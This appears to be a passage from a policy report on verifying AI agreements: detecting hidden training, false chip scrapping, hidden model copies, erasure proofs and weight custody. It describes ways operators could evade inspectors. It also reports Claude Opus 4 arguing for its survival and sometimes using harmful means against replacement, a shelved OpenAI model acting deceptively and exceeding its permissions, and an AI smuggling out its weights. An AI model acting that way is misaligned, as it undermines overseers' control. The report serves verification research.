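At that rate, a site would produce roughly one false alarm every three years, far fewer than 10,000 separate probes would. But the researchers tested the method on simulated power use, and they had to build their own model of how inference uses power. They also allotted 90% of the peak AI load to the main training run, so the test gives little evidence about how the method would perform on a small job in a large data center. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

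Traffic between chips might reveal smaller jobs, because chips that train a model together must exchange data. One idea from the discussion of MIRI's system overview is to sample network links at random, so that the operator can't predict which ones inspectors will examine. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach, including how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s could provide some of the missing error rates.

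### What a field trial would need

In the laboratory experiments, researchers controlled both the chips and the measuring equipment. Rahman and Tajdari redesigned their disguises over five rounds to exploit their classifier's weaknesses, but Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector. A state could have engineers study a detector for months, and it might tamper with the probes, which Kimpson assumed the operator couldn't touch. A commercial data center may serve dozens of models under changing demand, and the experiments don't show how many baseline recordings that would require.

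A field trial would need a working data center with real customers, at least 1,000 chips and more than one chip type. A reasonable target would be one false alarm per chip per year, or about 27 a day for 10,000 chips. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this target, inspectors would need about three chip-years of monitoring without a false alarm. A thousand chips could provide that in 26 hours if their errors were independent. Errors probably aren't independent, so the trial should last for months and include several software updates and model changes.

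A separate team should try to hide training from the inspectors, at times the inspectors don't know in advance. This team should have full control of the site's software and permission to attack the sealed meters and the baseline recordings. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programs and adversarial testing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on recomputation, sensors and related methods, so there are probably enough specialists to staff both sides. The two teams should agree in advance on what counts as a detection, and publish the attempts the inspectors missed and the hours they spent on false alarms.

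Even this trial would take place with the owner's consent, so it couldn't reproduce what happens when a government delays inspectors at the gate, orders employees to lie or cuts power to the meters. The United States and China could run a more realistic trial by each opening a small data center to the other's inspectors and letting its own engineers try to deceive them.

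## Retired chips and retired models

An owner who can't disguise the work on a monitored chip could report the chip as scrapped and use it elsewhere. Inspectors keeping an inventory balance would subtract it from their count and stop looking for it. A company can similarly withdraw a model from sale and keep running it internally.

### How long AI chips last

A false report that a chip was scrapped is convincing only if real chips wear out at about the age reported. Company accounts give one estimate of that age. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. A longer period raises reported profits, so these figures may overstate how long chips last, but some chips outlast them. Microsoft rented out machines with Nvidia's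 V100 until September 2025, eight years after Nvidia launched the chip. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said the same year that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. While chips are this scarce, a claim to have scrapped working three-year-old chips would be suspicious.

Chips also break. Meta put 148 of the interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 training run down to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. With 16,384 chips, the yearly rate was

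(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%.

Fewer chips than that fail permanently, because a restart or a repair fixes some faults. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia AI chips, including types the United States had barred from export to China. One firm repaired up to 500 a month. A chip that its owner has honestly written off can therefore be repaired and used by someone else.

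This uncertainty leaves room for cheating. Suppose 3% of a company's million H100s fail each year and the company reports 5%. The extra 2% is 20,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. General failure statistics wouldn't expose the lie, since failure rates depend on a chip's type, its age and how hot it runs. The manufacturer's warranty records might expose it, because owners normally want a replacement for a chip that fails under warranty, and 20,000 failures without a claim would look odd.

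Resale is harder to track because companies report it together with recycling. Microsoft says it reused or recycled 90.9% of its retired servers and components in 2024. An inspector would need separate figures for reuse and recycling, although a combined figure makes sense for measuring waste. Hobbyists still buy used V100s cheaply and fit them into ordinary computers with adapters, even though a V100 has only about an eighth of an H100's 16-bit speed.

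### Proving that a chip is gone

An owner could offer several kinds of evidence that a chip no longer works for anyone.

| Evidence | What it proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number on a scrap list | Which chip the owner claims to have scrapped | Whether the chip still exists |
| Recycler's certificate | A second firm supports the claim | Whether the recycler is honest and checked what it received |
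| Return to the manufacturer | The chip has left the owner | Whether the manufacturer repaired and resold it |
| Shredding in front of an inspector | The object in the shredder no longer exists | Whether it was the chip on the list |
| Signed reply from the chip, then shredding in front of an inspector | That particular chip no longer exists | Very little, if the inspector never loses sight of it |

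The last method works only on chips that can still sign a message, and many chips are shredded because they can't. For those chips, an inspector has to rely on markings, which an owner can copy onto a cheap fake. This worry is realistic, since smugglers allegedly showed inspectors replica servers. The inspector could pick a few processors at random from each batch and have a laboratory examine them before the rest are shredded.

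Returning chips to the manufacturer is convenient because warranty returns already work this way and the manufacturer can identify its own products. A return is good evidence that a chip has been retired when the manufacturer has no stake in the owner's declaration. In an agreement between the United States and China, it would be much weaker evidence for Huawei chips, because a Chinese company would be vouching for China's declaration.

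*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes security cameras mainly to ensure that declared chips don't leave their data centers. Retired chips routinely leave, so an owner could get working chips past the cameras by passing them off as retired. Shredding retired chips on site would avoid the problem. Otherwise, inspectors would have to seal each shipment and open it at its destination.

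Keeping every chip on the declared inventory until an inspector has seen its remains would remove much of the temptation to report working chips as dead. Owners would store dead chips in a sealed container until the next inspection. Chips lost in a fire or a shipping accident would stay on the inventory as missing, and an agreement could cap the number of missing chips per country. An honest owner would need some storage space, but an owner trying to hide 20,000 working chips would have to produce that many convincing dead ones.

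### Why a withdrawn model still matters

Anyone with a copy of a withdrawn model's weights, including a thief, can still run the model or train it further. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including one with 70 billion parameters, using a single GPU and less than $200 per model. A withdrawn model's safeguards therefore give little protection once somebody else has its weights.

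Retired weights can also become part of new models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI canceled the model's planned October release after it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI still plans to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before the developer teaches it to behave as an assistant.

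Reusing the base model may be reasonable, especially if Astra's faults came from later training. But a declaration that listed Astra only as "canceled" would mislead a regulator, because a large part of the model would remain in use under other names. The regulator would need to know which models were built from which.

Old weights are also evidence. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. Investigators can learn from logs what such a model did, but they need to run the same model to find out whether it would do so again or whether a proposed fix would have stopped it. They also need to know that the company has given them the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that could verify that the weights being evaluated match those deployed. A cheaper precaution would be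 to deposit a hash of the weights with a regulator on the day a model goes into use.

### What developers do with old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public and, from then on, those of models it uses significantly inside the company. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences the model expresses, and store the transcript with a report. It does not promise to act on those preferences.

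Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The company also thinks models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced, though it calls this the most speculative reason. Another reason is safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it sometimes turned to harmful means when ethical ones weren't available. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights survive.

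Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. Paying subscribers can still use it in the company's app and developers can request it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also gave it a newsletter for its essays. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights costs far less, and Anthropic calls that a "small and low-cost first step".

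As a declaration, the commitment has gaps. Anthropic decides what counts as significant internal use, so the commitment might not cover a model that the company trained, tested and shelved. No outsider checks that Anthropic still has the weights, and the commitment doesn't require the company to report where it keeps them, how many copies exist or whether anyone is running them.

OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced a shutdown date, and "shutdown" once the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Customers normally get at least six months' notice for a generally available model, but may get only two weeks for a preview model. For example, OpenAI announced on 11 June that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. The notices cover access to a model, but not whether OpenAI keeps or deletes its weights. However, OpenAI says some developers may be able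 to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so it must keep at least some weights.

Cloud companies also hold copies of models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own service, so if OpenAI deleted a model, a regulator would still have to ask Microsoft whether a copy remained in its data centers. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* also uses the words "deprecated" and "retired" differently. A deprecated model is closed to new customers, and a retired one returns only error messages.

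Some developers publish the weights of their old models, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to newer models. Publication helps researchers, but it makes deletion permanently impossible because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

### What the law requires

China comes closest to requiring a declaration of retirement. Under rules in force since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion must file details with the country's internet regulator. If they end the service, they must cancel the filing within 20 working days and make "appropriate arrangements". In 2023, new rules extended the filing and cancellation duties to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The regulator learns that a service has closed, but the rules don't require the provider to delete the weights or report what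 became of them. A company that stops offering a chatbot but keeps the model for its own research can truthfully cancel its filing.

Besides the ten-year period for general-purpose models in the voluntary code of practice, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after they put a system on the market. An investigator could learn from the documentation how a company built and tested a system, but could not run the system from it. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal and recall in terms of availability and use, so a provider could comply and keep the weights.

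In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, advised that a regulator could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data if milder measures weren't enough.

The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered companies to delete algorithms. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to delete face recognition models trained on customers' pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the commission ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition models and to tell outside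 firms to delete what they had built from Rite Aid's images.

The commission required Everalbum only to send a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The commission's orders generally rely on such sworn reports, which give executives a good reason not to lie but don't show outsiders that the files are gone. That may be enough for a photo app whose old face recognition model is worth little to anyone else. A company would have much more to gain by keeping a leading language model, and none of the companies in these cases was asked to delete one.

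### The missing declaration

Proposals for declaring compute don't fill this gap. The log that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep would record a retired model whenever somebody ran it, so it would expose continued internal use. Researchers have also proposed that companies disclose what their internal models can do and how they use them. Neither report would include a model that was only stored. None of the proposed agreements between states would require a list of retired models and the fate of their weights, either.

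This omission would matter most under a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, took about five times as many operations to train as the draft would allow for a new model, and the largest private models took far more. A shelved model that a company had finished just before the ban could therefore be more capable than anything the company's competitors could legally build. A state could also run it at a site too small for satellites to find.

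A declaration could cover retired models without revealing their weights. For each model above some size, the company would state when it closed each channel, where copies remain, whether anyone still runs the model and which newer models it built from it. It would also give a hash of the weights. An inspector could check the listed copies fairly easily but would need a different technique to check a claim of deletion.

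### Proving that a memory is empty

An owner can prove that data has been deleted from a single device by filling the device's memory with other data. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. In the simplest version, the inspector sends the device a random string as large as its whole memory and asks for it back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment when the inspector and the device hold the same data, and that data is as large as the device's writable memory, leaving no room for anything else. The string has to be random so that the device can't compress it, and newly generated so that the device can't have prepared a shortcut.

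Suppose a device with 10 terabytes of memory is secretly keeping a one-terabyte model. It has room for only nine of the ten terabytes that the inspector sends. If the inspector wants everything back, the device has to guess about eight trillion bits. The inspector can save time by requesting small blocks chosen at random after the transfer. Each request has a 10% chance of landing in the missing part, so the chance that the device can answer 100 requests is

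0.9^100 ≈ 0.003%.

A real AI server has several kinds of memory. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, has 640 gigabytes of memory on the chips, two terabytes of main memory and about 34 terabytes of flash drives. The inspector has to fill them all at once, or the operator could move the model from the drives to the main memory while the inspector fills the drives. At 10 gigabytes per second, sending the 37 terabytes needed to fill them takes about an hour.

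Flash drives also contain spare storage blocks that ordinary software can't reach. If these add 7% to a drive's capacity, which is common, the server's drives have about 2.4 terabytes in reserve. An operator who had altered the drives' internal software could hide two copies of the model there. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but this takes far too much time and money. Drives cost little compared with AI chips, so inspectors would probably do better to have them shredded and use the erasure test only for memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, though cutting the power might be easier still.

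A dishonest device could also pass the random data to an accomplice and fetch pieces back when the inspector asks for them. Most earlier software-based protocols assumed that the device could not get outside help. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) developed three protocols and proved them secure under the weaker assumption that the link to the accomplice is relatively slow. An inspector can expose a distant accomplice by timing the answers, as in a location check, but an accomplice in the next rack responds almost as quickly as the device, so in a data center the inspector would still have to unplug the network cables.

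The test shows only that the model is absent from one device at one moment. The operator could have copied the model onto a drive the day before, stored the drive elsewhere, and then genuinely erased the server. Nothing on the server would reveal the copy, because copying a file doesn't change the original. An inspector who repeated the test on every server in the country would learn only that the model was not on those servers.

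A developer can offer better evidence of deletion if it plans ahead by storing the weights only in encrypted form and keeping the key inside a few tamper-resistant devices. Destroying those devices then makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. But the weights have to be decrypted to run, so inspectors would need confidence that nobody had ever taken out a decrypted copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data center, so that inspectors can monitor every running copy of a model. The same security would make a later claim of deletion much more believable if it had been in place since the end of training.

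### Keep or delete

The basic argument for keeping weights is that deletion can't be undone, and storage is cheap. A developer that deletes a model can no longer investigate an incident that comes to light later, repeat an old experiment, or make amends if models turn out to have interests. thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's promises excellent first steps that went beyond anything at other AI companies, and wanted more done to keep old models accessible. *Model weight preservation* treats the commitment as a good precedent but finds the case for preservation as a direct help to models philosophically weaker than it looks.

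The case for deletion is strongest when the model itself is dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines Anthropic suddenly having to shut down an AI with dangerous abilities in biological weapons, hacking or self-improvement. If the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI could smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that in such a case Anthropic should not honor its commitment to preserve the weights.

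This objection is awkward for Anthropic because its promise is meant to make models less inclined to resist being shut down, and Haggstrom would delete the model whose resistance would be most dangerous. An exception for dangerous models would weaken the reassurance for those models in particular. But an unconditional promise would require Anthropic to guard a potentially catastrophic file for as long as the company exists, and Haggstrom's side seems to have the stronger argument here.

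People whose data a company has misused have a different reason to want the model deleted, since a company that keeps the model keeps the benefit of the misuse. But a lawsuit can create reasons to preserve material as well as delete it. The New York Times asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles in its copyright suit against OpenAI. In 2025 a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, because they might be evidence. The order covered logs, not weights, but a party that wants to prove what a model learned has a similar reason to want the model kept until the trial ends.

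The choice is easier for most retired models than these arguments suggest. The danger of a stolen model depends on what else the thief could get, and free models often match what the best private ones could do a few years earlier. Stealing Claude Opus 3 today would gain a criminal very little, so preserving models like it is a sensible default. A shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra is different because it is as capable as the models now on sale and its developer has found it less trustworthy. For such a model, neither keeping a copy on the company's ordinary servers nor deleting it immediately looks attractive.

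### Sealed custody

A middle course would be to keep one encrypted copy offline and divide the key among several holders. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a key into five shares so that any three reconstruct it but two reveal nothing about it. The developer, a regulator, a court and two independent laboratories might hold one share each. If each share had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, a thief would have about a 0.008% chance of getting three that year, and would also need the encrypted file.

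The holders could agree in advance on what justifies opening the copy, such as an incident investigation or a court order, and on a date for deciding whether to destroy it. Delaying that decision would help because the model would become less dangerous as others caught up, and investigators would have time to finish. The main drawback is that the developer could no longer use the weights to train new models. OpenAI would presumably object, given its plans for Astra's base model.

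Custody has the same limit as erasure, because depositing one copy doesn't prove that the developer kept no other. After smallpox was eradicated, for example, governments gathered the known samples of the virus into two laboratories, one American and one Russian, which the World Health Organization inspects. Its member states agreed in 1996 to destroy the samples in 1999, but have postponed this ever since, largely because some researchers still want them. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six more vials, which had been there since the 1950s.
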